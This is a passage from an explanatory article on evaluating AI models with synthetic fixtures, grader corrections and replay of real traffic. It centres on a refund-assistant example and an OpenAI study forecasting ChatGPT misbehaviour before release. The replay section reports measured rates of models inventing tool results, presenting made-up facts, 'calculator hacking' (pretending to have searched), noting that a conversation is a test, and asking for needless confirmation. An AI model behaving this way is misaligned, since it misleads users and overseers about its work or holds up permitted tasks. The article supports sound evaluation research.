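The builder should then put the irregularities into the fixture at the measured rates. If 31% of real messages lack an order number, 31% of the generated ones should too. If the generator is asked for a typical message, its output will again vary too little, which made the old test too easy. Kim and colleagues kept the measured proportions of requests with and without miscellaneous details, but meant every request to sound like a casual command, the most common style, although only 51% of the real requests contained a command. They also left out the 12% of real requests that gave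 more information.

Test data can match how often each feature occurs in real messages but not how often features occur together. Suppose 31% of customers omit the order number, 18% attach a photo, and 15% do both, because many of them photograph the product instead of looking up the number. If a program adds the two features independently, only about 5.6% of its messages will have both. To avoid this, the shop can pick a real case at random, note which details are missing, what is attached and how untidy the records are, and then invent a customer and purchase with the same pattern.

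Drawing patterns this way also keeps each kind of request at its real share. If the builder adds cases of a rare kind, such as payment time-outs, the results for those cases need to be weighted, as in the real sample.

### Leaving out what customers leave out

A language model told to be vague may leave out details that a real user would include. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared detailed SWE-bench problems that GPT-4o had shortened with problems that programmers had described vaguely themselves. The programmers' descriptions contained more code, error messages, links and unfinished sentences. A real user may paste a whole error message and never say what the program should have done.

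Anyone building a fixture of incomplete problems has to choose which details to remove and check that nothing else has changed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) made three incomplete versions of each of 500 problems by removing randomly chosen kinds of information. The researchers checked 50 by hand to see whether the right information was gone, the rest remained and the text was still plausible. Random removal suits an experiment on which information matters, but a fixture meant to predict performance needs to omit each kind of information as often as real users do.

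Removing a detail from a request can change the correct response. If a customer who has bought one kettle asks for a refund without giving the order number, the assistant can find the order. If she has bought two, it has to ask which one she means. A pass-or-fail score would not show how the assistant went wrong. Ji and colleagues counted separately the runs in which an agent completed the task safely, acted on the wrong target, or did more than the instruction covered. They sorted the runs in which the agent took no action into questions, refusals and postponements. When instructions were incomplete, the agents mostly guessed. The shop should likewise count refunds on the wrong order separately from unnecessary refusals.

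Removing too much information from a task makes the test unfair. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* gives an example in which hidden tests require a new function to have one exact name, so an agent that writes the same function under another name fails. The paper recommends revealing only the new names that the solution and the tests share. On 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, this revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of the tasks. Hints that revealed 4.8 to 17.2 names per task raised the solve rate only to between 70.2% and 72.5%. In the refund test, the equivalent rule is to mark the assistant wrong only for something it could have looked up or asked about.

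### Cluttered records and simulated customers

If real customers have seven orders on average, a test database with one order per customer removes the work of finding the right order. The test database should contain cancelled orders, duplicate accounts, old addresses, half-finished refunds and staff notes full of abbreviations, all in roughly the same proportions as the real database. If the shop's server still holds last year's refund policy alongside the current one, the fixture should include both.

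A simulated customer's opening message can follow real examples closely, but in a longer conversation the customer also has to react to the assistant. *NatCS* (2023) describes a collection of invented customer-service conversations that were based on features of real ones and, by several measures, resembled them more than earlier collections did. For the refund assistant, a program can choose each customer's behaviour at random, using rates from the archive, before a language model writes any replies. One customer might know the purchase date but not the order number, answer one question at a time, and leave after the third. The shop should then count these behaviours in the finished conversations, because simulated customers are often more cooperative than real ones, whatever their instructions.

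A simulated customer also shouldn't know more than a real one would. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o play the person who reported a bug, answering only from the original report and otherwise saying that it didn't have the information. But the researchers also told it which files needed changing, which a real user often wouldn't know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of problems when it got this information from the simulated user and 37.9% when it didn't. However, it got the information for only 9% of problems, and those may have been easier anyway. Another model, Qwen 3 Coder, did slightly worse when it had the information.

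### A fixture for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop rebuilds its test of 1,000 requests. It records the patterns of 400 archived conversations and draws one pattern at random for each new case. A program creates a customer, a purchase and a database record that fit the pattern, and works out the correct outcome from the refund policy. A language model then writes the opening message from a card listing what the customer knows and will mention. Two employees check a sample of the outcomes, partly to catch cases where staff would allow a few days' grace.

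The shop makes its changes one at a time and runs the assistant after each.

| Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Original synthetic test | 91.5% |
| With the real mix of requests | 83.5% |
| With messages as short and informal as customers' | 83.0% |
| With details missing as in the archive | 78.0% |
| With cluttered records and payment failures | 75.0% |

The assistant scored 72% on the 200 held-out real cases, with a margin of error of about six points, so a score of 75% is consistent with real use. The new wording made almost no difference, while the missing details lowered the score by five points. The shop should still run several assistants on both sets, because the new fixture might be roughly accurate for this assistant but not for another.

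Employees who answer customers then look at 100 pairs of cases, each with one real case and one from the fixture, and try to pick the real one. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers, and rarely more than 60. They get 71, and explain that real customers often mention an earlier phone call. The shop can now count such mentions in the archive and add them to the fixture.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) also used a model's internal signals, applying a simple classifier to them to score how closely prompts resembled real use, then rewriting the prompts to raise that score. The share classified as real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, compared with 15.1% after random rewording, but most of the rewritten prompts still looked like tests to the classifier.

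### Programming problems rewritten as real requests

Kim and colleagues measured how this sort of repair affects scores. They rewrote 381 problems from SWE-bench Verified and Pro, leaving the code and hidden tests unchanged, and ran seven models three times on both versions.

| Model | Solved, original problems | Solved, realistic requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% |
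| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% |

Scores were 6.4 points lower on average on the realistic problems than on the original ones, and MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. It went from 0.6 points behind DeepSeek V4 Flash to 2.4 points ahead. It also overtook Qwen3.7 Plus, but this is weaker evidence of a change in rank, because MiMo trailed by only 1.0 point on the original problems and led by only 0.5 on the realistic ones. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo and Qwen, but the averages in the table give only 1.5.

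To find the cause of the lower scores, they tested four of the models on versions with different information. Changing the style alone made no difference on average for bug fixes, and the small fall for feature requests could be due to chance. Removing the miscellaneous details, the information about the user's computer and the steps to reproduce a bug lowered the score by 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points. A fixture with short, casual messages that still stated the desired behaviour would therefore have looked fairly realistic but hardly changed the score.

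In an earlier project, *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang also rewrote benchmark problems using patterns from real developers' interactions. Kim and colleagues point out that the project changed several properties of each problem at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the scores.

The realistic versions of the problems may be too hard. The hidden tests still require the desired behaviour even when the request no longer mentions it, and the agents couldn't ask a developer about it, as they could in a real session. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure success on the 718 real requests, so their results show that missing information lowers scores, but not that the new scores are closer to performance in use. The comparison didn't include the strongest models available, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.

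### A health-advice filter in production

Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, used synthetic data to train a filter that detects health advice in a language model's output. To make the data, they asked a language model what question each existing text might answer, then had it answer that question. The new answers should resemble real outputs more closely than the original texts, because a language model wrote them.

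The researchers tested four versions of the filter on HeAL, a benchmark in which 241 of 402 texts contain health advice, and on 5,000 production outputs, of which only eight contain it.

| Training data | Accuracy, HeAL | Accuracy, production | False-positive rate, production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 81.3% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Synthetic texts | 82.1% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Synthetic general texts and existing health texts | 75.6% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
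| The same, followed by synthetic health texts | 85.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

Training on synthetic texts alone gave fewer false alarms in production than training on the existing datasets, which suggests that the method worked. The version that did worst on HeAL was the most accurate in production, but accuracy is as poor a measure here as it was for the vulnerability detectors, because only 8 of the 5,000 outputs contained health advice. A program that never reported health advice would have been 99.84% accurate, better than all four filters.

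The rounded figures imply that the most accurate filter raised about 35 false alarms and missed three of the eight pieces of advice. The filter with the best HeAL score raised about 143 false alarms but seems to have missed none. Eight cases are too few to show how often either filter misses advice, and finding 100 at the same rate would take about 62,500 outputs. A fixture with many realistic examples of advice could give a rough estimate much sooner, as long as the builder recorded how rare advice is in production.

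### Faults in data preparation

A model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription may combine information from several tables. If the system fails to match a customer to the table of recent activity, it may record zero activity for someone who uses the service every day. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces such faults to estimate a model's performance before anyone knows who has cancelled.

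They measure how often each fault occurs in current data, introduce it at the same rate into older data with known outcomes, and run the model on the damaged copy to estimate its performance on current data. They also reweight the older cases to match the current mix of customers, using only information that the faults haven't affected. Their experiments used real datasets with faults they added themselves, so they could compare the estimates with the model's true performance. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, in points, when the fault was missing data.

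| Method of estimation | Twelve public datasets | Subscription cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the old score still holds | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Match the current mix only | 3.8 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Reproduce the faults only | 4.0 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| Do both | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Doing both gave the best estimates except for loan defaults, where the old score was slightly closer. Even there, doing both gave an accuracy estimate that was off by 1.5 points instead of 6.7.

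Leest and colleagues also simulated twelve weeks of the cancellation model with five planted faults. In week 6, the system failed to find profiles for a substantial share of customers, but fixing this would have barely improved the predictions. A change in how the system recorded payment types did more damage. Counting irregularities therefore doesn't show which ones matter most.

In week 8 the model's performance dropped sharply, and the method didn't detect it. The drop occurred even without the planted faults, as the cancellation rate almost doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues didn't establish the cause. In most of their experiments, they also assumed that engineers had identified every fault, which is harder to do in a real system.

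### Fixtures that look real but omit the cause of errors

A study of software testing shows that a realistic-looking test can be badly misleading. A *fuzzer* searches for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on real programs with deliberately inserted bugs. For three of these programs, the paper also lists 50 publicly reported bugs that the original programmers had introduced by accident. In those three, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 inserted bugs and none of the 50 accidental ones.

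The inserted bugs did crash the programs, but they were probably in the wrong places. The main insertion tool ran each program on sample inputs and put bugs in the code that those inputs reached. Fuzzers reach such code easily, and the accidental bugs lay further from it. Later versions of the tool inserted bugs that were harder to find, but still easier than accidental ones.

The refund fixture could have a similar fault. It includes photos with 18% of requests, as in real use, but if a generator makes each photo from the customer's message, the two will always agree. Real customers sometimes photograph the wrong product or a different defect. If such mismatches cause many of the assistant's real errors, the fixture leaves out an important problem, even if employees find it convincing. The assistant's overall score could still be about right if the test is too hard in some other way.

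To look for causes of error that the fixture lacks, the shop can take 40 development cases that the assistant got wrong and build a fixture case modelled on each. It should run the assistant again on both sets, because some of the original errors may have been chance. Suppose the assistant now fails on 30 of the real cases but only 14 of the copies. The shop then swaps the real message, record or photo into each copy, one at a time. If the real photos bring back most of the missing failures, the shop should measure how often photos in the archive contradict the messages and add contradictory photos to the fixture at that rate. It should check the new version against a fresh set of real cases, because it has adjusted the fixture to fit these 40.

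## Combining a small real sample with a large synthetic or machine-graded one

The shop now has three sets of cases: the original 1,000 generated requests, 200 held-out real ones labelled by employees, and 5,000 unlabelled real ones from the same period. The 200 labelled cases give a success rate of 72%, with a margin of error of about six points. The shop wants to use the other cases to narrow that margin, but pooling the generated and labelled cases would give the wrong rate, 88%, with a margin of less than two points.

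Researchers use "synthetic data" to mean both invented inputs and labels that a model assigns to real inputs. A model can mislabel real inputs, and invented inputs can differ from real ones even when every label is correct, so the two problems need separate corrections.

### Weighting generated cases

*Importance weighting* makes each generated case count in proportion to how much more common such cases are in real use. The weight of a case x is

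w(x) = p_real(x) / p_syn(x)

and the estimate is the average of w(x)·s(x), where s(x) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This works because the generator's own frequencies cancel out:

Σ p_syn(x) · [p_real(x) / p_syn(x)] · s(x) = Σ p_real(x) · s(x)

For the refund assistant, the simplest weights depend only on the kind of request.

| Kind of request | Generated cases | Weight | Sum of squared weights |
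|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 800 | 40% / 80% = 0.5 | 200 |
| Incomplete | 150 | 35% / 15% = 2.33 | 817 |
| Several issues at once | 50 | 25% / 5% = 5 | 1,250 |

The result is the same 83.5% that reweighting by kind gave earlier. It is less precise than the original 91.5%, because the 50 requests with several issues now make up a quarter of the estimate. The *effective sample size* is a rough measure of this loss:

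n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 2,267 ≈ 441

The thousand weighted cases are therefore about as informative as 441 unweighted ones. Even that figure is slightly too high, because the formula assumes that results vary equally within every kind of request, and here they vary most where the weights are largest. The margin of error grows from 1.7 points to 3.9. If the shop generated a thousand new requests in the real proportions, the margin would be 2.2 points, so weighting is mainly useful when new cases are expensive.

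Finer weights can close some of the remaining gap to the true 72.05% if the generator wrote at least a few hard cases. Suppose 10 of the 150 incomplete requests lack two details instead of one, and the assistant succeeds on 5 of those 10 and on 115 of the other 140. If half of all real incomplete requests lack two details, each of the 10 gets a weight of 17.5, and the overall estimate falls to 78.6%. But the effective sample size also falls, to about 211, and much of the estimate depends on those 10 requests.

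A classifier trained on equal numbers of generated and real messages can supply finer weights. If it gives a message a probability c of being real, the weight is c / (1 − c), so a generated message with a probability of 95% counts 19 times. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* that such weights can be very unstable for text. The weights also correct for every difference the classifier finds, including polite greetings that don't affect the refund, and each unnecessary correction reduces the effective sample size.

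Types of case that the generator produced very rarely are almost as hard to correct for as those it never produced. In three of the scene types that Zhi and colleagues examined, the generator produced so few small objects that each would need a weight of 24 to 71 to match their share among real objects.

### Correcting an automatic grader

The 5,000 unlabelled requests are real, so they need no weights. The shop can run the assistant on them and have an automatic grader judge the results, but must then correct for the grader's mistakes.

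Let h be 1 if people judge that the assistant handled a case correctly and 0 if they don't, and let g be the grader's verdict on the same case. The shop wants the average of h over all real requests, which it can write as

E[h] = E[g] + E[h − g]

The grader's pass rate, E[g], needs no human labels, so the shop can estimate it from a large number of cases, N. The correction E[h − g] needs both verdicts, so it comes from the small labelled sample of n cases:

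estimate = (average of g on the N cases) + (average of h − g on the n cases)

This is *prediction-powered inference*, which Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply to the evaluation of AI systems. Suppose the grader passes 80% of the 5,000 unlabelled cases, and its verdicts on the 200 labelled ones compare with people's as follows:

| | People pass | People fail |
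|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 138 | 20 |
| Grader fails | 6 | 36 |

The grader wrongly passes 10% of these cases and wrongly fails 3%, so it passes 79% while people pass 72%. The corrected estimate is 80% + (72% − 79%) = 73%.

The precision depends on the variance of the two averages:

Var = Var(g)/N + Var(h − g)/n

Var(g) is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The difference h − g is −1 in 10% of cases, +1 in 3% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.13 − 0.07² = 0.1251. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.16/5,000 + 0.1251/200 = 0.00066, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points. With the 200 human labels alone, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the shop would need about 307 human labels to reach 2.6. Almost all the uncertainty in the combined estimate comes from the 200 labelled cases.

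A poor grader can make the estimate worse. If it wrongly passed 20% of cases and wrongly failed 13%, the correction would still be seven points, but the standard error would rise to 4.1 points. Boyeau and colleagues therefore also describe a version that multiplies g by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, in both averages. The estimate stays right on average for any fixed λ, because whatever λ adds in one average it subtracts in the other. The best value is

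λ* = Cov(h, g) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(g)]

which is about 0.70 for the refund grader. The estimate becomes 72.7%, with a standard error of 2.4 points, as precise as about 346 human labels. If labelling a case takes two employees five minutes each, the 146 extra labels would have taken them about 24 hours in total. For a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to people's, λ* is zero and the shop simply uses its human labels.

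Boyeau and colleagues tested the method on fully labeled datasets. They hid most of the labels, made the estimate, compared it with the result from all the labels, and repeated this 250 times.

| Systems tested | Source of machine verdicts | Gain in effective human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Five image classifiers | Each classifier's own confidence | About 50% |
| Seven models that predict the effects of protein mutations | Another such model | About 50% |
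| Twenty chatbots, compared in pairs | GPT-4o mini | 20% to 25% |

The intervals for these estimates contained the true value about as often as they should. On the protein data, the version without λ did worse than human labels alone. In another test, with 10,000 labelled pictures, the gain for image classifiers was only 29%. That test had about four unlabelled pictures for each labelled one, which limits how much the unlabelled ones can add.

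*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees (2025)* modifies this method by adjusting how much weight the grader gets as evidence about its accuracy accumulates, and by returning to human labels if the grader is too inaccurate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges (2026)* uses the grader's two error rates instead of its average error. In a simple version of that idea, the shop notes that the refund grader passes 95.8% of the cases people pass and 35.7% of those they fail, and solves

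0.80 = 0.958·θ + 0.357·(1 − θ)

for the true success rate θ, which gives 73.7%. The choice matters more if the shop reuses its old labels later. Suppose real success falls to 60% next quarter and the grader's two rates stay the same. The grader would pass 71.8% of cases, and subtracting the old seven points would give 64.8%, while the equation would give the correct 60%. If the assistant starts to fail in new ways that the grader can't spot, both corrections will be wrong and the shop will need new labels.

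### How much a grader can save

A grader can't replace most of the human labels, however many cases it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider methods that are right on average, draw their cases at random and use only the two sets of pass-or-fail verdicts. They prove that prediction-powered inference with the best λ is the most precise of these. It multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

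1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. For the refund grader ρ² is 0.44, so the limit is 1.78, and the 200 labels can never be worth more than about 357. The shop already gets 346 from 5,000 graded cases, so grading a million more would add almost nothing.

The limit is stricter when the grader agrees with people no more often than the tested system succeeds. If it still agrees with them on at least half of the cases, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the human labels are worth at most twice their number. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 95% of cases and a grader judges 95% of cases correctly. The grader then makes as many mistakes as the assistant has failures. If half of those mistakes are wrong passes and half are wrong fails, 200 human labels are worth only about 258.

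Dorner and colleagues checked this on multiple-choice questions and on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. The best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the grader gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the gain also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B. These models are all from 2024 or earlier. Newer graders are more accurate, but so are the systems they judge, and the theorem depends on their relative accuracy.

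The limit of two doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a grader that can see the final refund and the full order record may find errors that the assistant could not avoid during the conversation. Dorner and colleagues also expect that sampling separately from different kinds of case could help somewhat, but in their experiments it rarely saved more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

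An uncorrected grader, like a generator that writes its own answer key, can rank systems in the wrong order and even reverse the order completely. Suppose the shop uses an old model's answers as the key to 100 yes-or-no questions, and the old model is right on 80. Assistant A gets the same 80 right plus five more, for a true score of 85%, while B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, for 95%. Mistakes they share with the old model count as correct. A shares 15 and B shares five, so A scores 95% against the key and B scores 85%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the questions have two possible answers and the new systems get right everything the old one does. In a less artificial test, they used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the key for ten leading models, and the ranking changed considerably.

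A high rate of agreement with people therefore isn't enough to justify using a grader without correction. At 87% agreement, the grader's average error can be as large as 13 points in either direction, and it can differ from one assistant to another. In the worst case, the shop could trust the grader's ranking of two assistants only if their true scores differed by more than 26 points. The shop should check the correction for each new version of the assistant, because a seven-point correction that is right for one version may be wrong for the next.

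### When the labelled and unlabelled cases differ

Prediction-powered inference works only if both sets of cases represent the same real requests. Suppose the shop replaces the 5,000 real requests with 5,000 generated ones, of which the grader passes 93%. The formula gives 93% − 7% = 86%, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%, although the true rate is about 72%. The correction removes the grader's error on real cases, but the estimate still includes the difference between its pass rates on the two sets:

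E_syn[g] − E_real[g] = 93% − 79% = 14 points

With λ at 0.70, the estimate would still be about 82%, because the formula for λ reduces variance but doesn't account for this bias. The shop couldn't detect the bias from the calculation, since the interval would be about as narrow as before.

The labelled cases can cause the same problem if employees label only the conversations they find interesting. Boyeau and colleagues simulated this by choosing labelled pictures that favoured one of ImageNet's thousand classes. Their intervals should have contained the true accuracy 90% of the time. Without importance weights on the labelled pictures, they did so 50% of the time with 50 labelled pictures and only 16% with 500, because the extra labels narrowed the interval around the wrong value. With the weights, they did so 91% to 94% of the time. However, the researchers had created the difference themselves,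 while a shop would have to work out how its samples differ.

Guerdan and colleagues combine the two corrections for cases in which the people who rate a system, or the outputs they rate, differ from those in deployment. Their method trains a model μ to predict people's ratings, partly from a language model's ratings, and then calculates

estimate = (average of μ on the target cases) + (weighted average of h − μ on the labelled cases)

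If the weights are right, the second average corrects μ's error. If μ is right, the differences h − μ average out to zero, and mistakes in the weights do little harm. Statisticians call such a method *doubly robust* because it works if either part is good enough. In simulations, including two built on real rating datasets, it tolerated larger sampling biases than earlier methods.

In principle, a shop could use this approach with labelled generated requests and unlabelled real ones. But the method assumes no labelling shift after accounting for each case's recorded features. If the only recorded feature is the kind of request, the method can't correct for real requests being harder. Including the full text may make the weights unstable.

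### Generated cases for small groups

A small group of customers may have so few labelled cases that even a corrected grader gives only a rough estimate. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) suggests training a generator on the whole real test set, using it to produce many cases from the small group, and running the tested model on those.

Generating synthetic cases for a small group adds no new information about the group, but it can reduce the effect of chance by using patterns from the rest of the data. The method assumes that those patterns also hold in the small group. If they don't, the generated cases may hide the difference that a test of the group should find.

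The researchers used tables of medical, census and financial data, and compared their estimates with results on much larger sets of real cases. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and sex, the average error was 11.9 points with generated cases and 20.3 with the small real test set. Small samples don't fully explain the difference, because the researchers left out groups with fewer than 100 cases. With 100 cases, chance alone would produce an average error in accuracy of at most about four points.

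The results also depend heavily on the generator. On census data, van Breugel and colleagues compared three generators across five racial groups:

| Generator | Error in estimated accuracy, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.3 to 17.6 points |
| Normalizing flow | 16.3 to 27.1 points |
| TVAE | 24.1 to 37.7 points |

CTGAN, which the researchers chose for their main experiments, was very accurate for four of the groups. Its 17.6-point error was for a group that made up 9% of the data, or about 190 people in a test set of 2,100. Measuring accuracy directly on 190 real people would usually give a result within seven points of the truth. The normalizing flow's data were also close to the real data by maximum mean discrepancy (0.0034, compared with 0.0014 for CTGAN), but its estimates were much worse.

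The researchers propose training several generators and comparing their results to show how uncertain an estimate is. When a group had fewer than ten real cases, the intervals became so wide that the researchers recommend collecting more data. The generators can also agree and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same few cases and can share the same mistake.

The method did better when the researchers used American cancer records to predict how well models would work on British patients. They gave the generator the British distribution of a few features, such as age, and it generated the rest. The average error in estimated accuracy was 2.3 points, compared with 21.5 for importance weighting, and the estimates ranked the models in the right order. The estimates were poor when the generator had the British distribution of only one feature. The researchers had also balanced both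 datasets so that half the patients had died, whereas 94% of patients in the full American dataset survived, so the result may not hold for the populations doctors see.

*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* later analysed theoretically how generated cases can help estimate one fixed model's average error from a small real sample. For requests with several issues, the shop has the simpler option of labelling more real cases. Its 5,000 unlabelled cases include about 1,250 such requests, and labelling a random 150 of them would reduce the margin of error for that kind from 14 points to seven.

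## Replaying real traffic before release and checking the forecast afterwards

Suppose the shop wants to replace the language model behind its assistant. It can use its 200 labelled cases to estimate how often the new model settles a request, but they are too few to reveal a fault that occurs once in a thousand replies. The shop also has many thousands of recorded conversations with the current assistant, which it can *replay* by giving the recorded messages to the new model and examining what the model does.

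OpenAI has published a detailed test of this idea, which it calls Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used replay to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release. OpenAI is reporting on its own method, and outsiders can't examine the private conversations it used.

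### The five steps

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the automatic grader that detects each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
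5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The candidate writes only one reply per conversation because the recorded customer was answering the old model. If the old model asked for an order number and the candidate asks for a purchase date, the customer's next recorded message answers the wrong question. A user simulator could continue the conversation, but Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments.

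Step 4 keeps the graders unchanged because a change in the grader can look like a change in the model. If the shop's grader starts counting a missing apology as a fault after launch, the measured fault rate will rise even if the assistant behaves exactly as forecast.

### What OpenAI replayed

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model, so these four releases gave three forecasts. All the models were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

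For GPT-5.4, the researchers made forecasts for 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine covered behaviour such as inventing a tool's results or remarking in the reasoning that the conversation was a test. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also left out temporary chats, business accounts and every conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. If the shop also left out conversations with attached files, its forecast would not cover the 18% of requests that come with a photo.

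Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The second comparison is between a random sample of real cases and real cases selected for difficulty, so it doesn't show how well a synthetic test would have forecast the same rates.

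### Whether a fault became more or less common

Challenging Prompts covered nine kinds of disallowed content, so there were 27 changes to forecast across the three launches. The table shows how often each method correctly forecast a rise or fall.

| Actual change in the rate | Replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

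Replay did much better on the large changes, which matter most when deciding whether to release. On the small changes, neither method did much better than guessing.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, and only the other three were predictions in the wrong direction. The ties were all in the extremism category. No model produced any extremist content on those prompts, so they couldn't predict whether it would rise or fall at any launch. Without extremism, replay was right on nine of ten large changes and Challenging Prompts on seven. The ties are still a weakness, because a test that every model passes can't warn of a change.

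Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4. For the other nine, the researchers reconstructed the forecasts after the models were in use. Replay's one mistake was among these nine. It forecast a drop in disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

### How close the rates were

The researchers measured the size of an error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. The error is 1.5 times if the forecast is 10 and the outcome is 15, or the reverse. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5 times. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

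| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, replay correctly predicted that false claims about tools would roughly triple. Its worst failure is in the last row, on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled and ended up 21 times as high as predicted. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

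Over all 20 categories, replay's forecasts were no better than assuming no change. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable the observed number of faults would be if the forecast were correct. Replay scored better in 11 categories and worse in nine, and its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its loss on made-up facts almost exactly cancelled its gain on false claims about tools, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

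Williams and colleagues point out that replay was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. That comparison favours replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in each of the 11. The developers also don't know before release which categories will change that much.

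The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, with all three launches combined. Much of this correlation arises because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

### When the forecasts were made

A forecast is most convincing if nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result. The researchers publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model was released. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

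The March forecasts did not do significantly better than either alternative. The April forecasts initially beat Challenging Prompts in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). The researchers then found and corrected two errors in their figures, both of which had favoured replay. The final result against Challenging Prompts was six of nine (p = 0.047), which the researchers say shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. In its announcement, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered but doesn't mention the revision after release.

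### Finding faults nobody was looking for

Replay can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has identified in advance. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search found it, so OpenAI could have used this method to catch it before release. This is only one success, with a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test.

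A search of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any kind it missed occurred in no more than about 0.003% of replies, but this assumes that the search finds every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

Rarer faults need another method. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI says its replays can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses deliberately hostile tests for rare and severe risks.

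### Outdated conversations and an unrealistic replay

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate of a fault when GPT-5.4 continues conversations recorded with GPT-5.2, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

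r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

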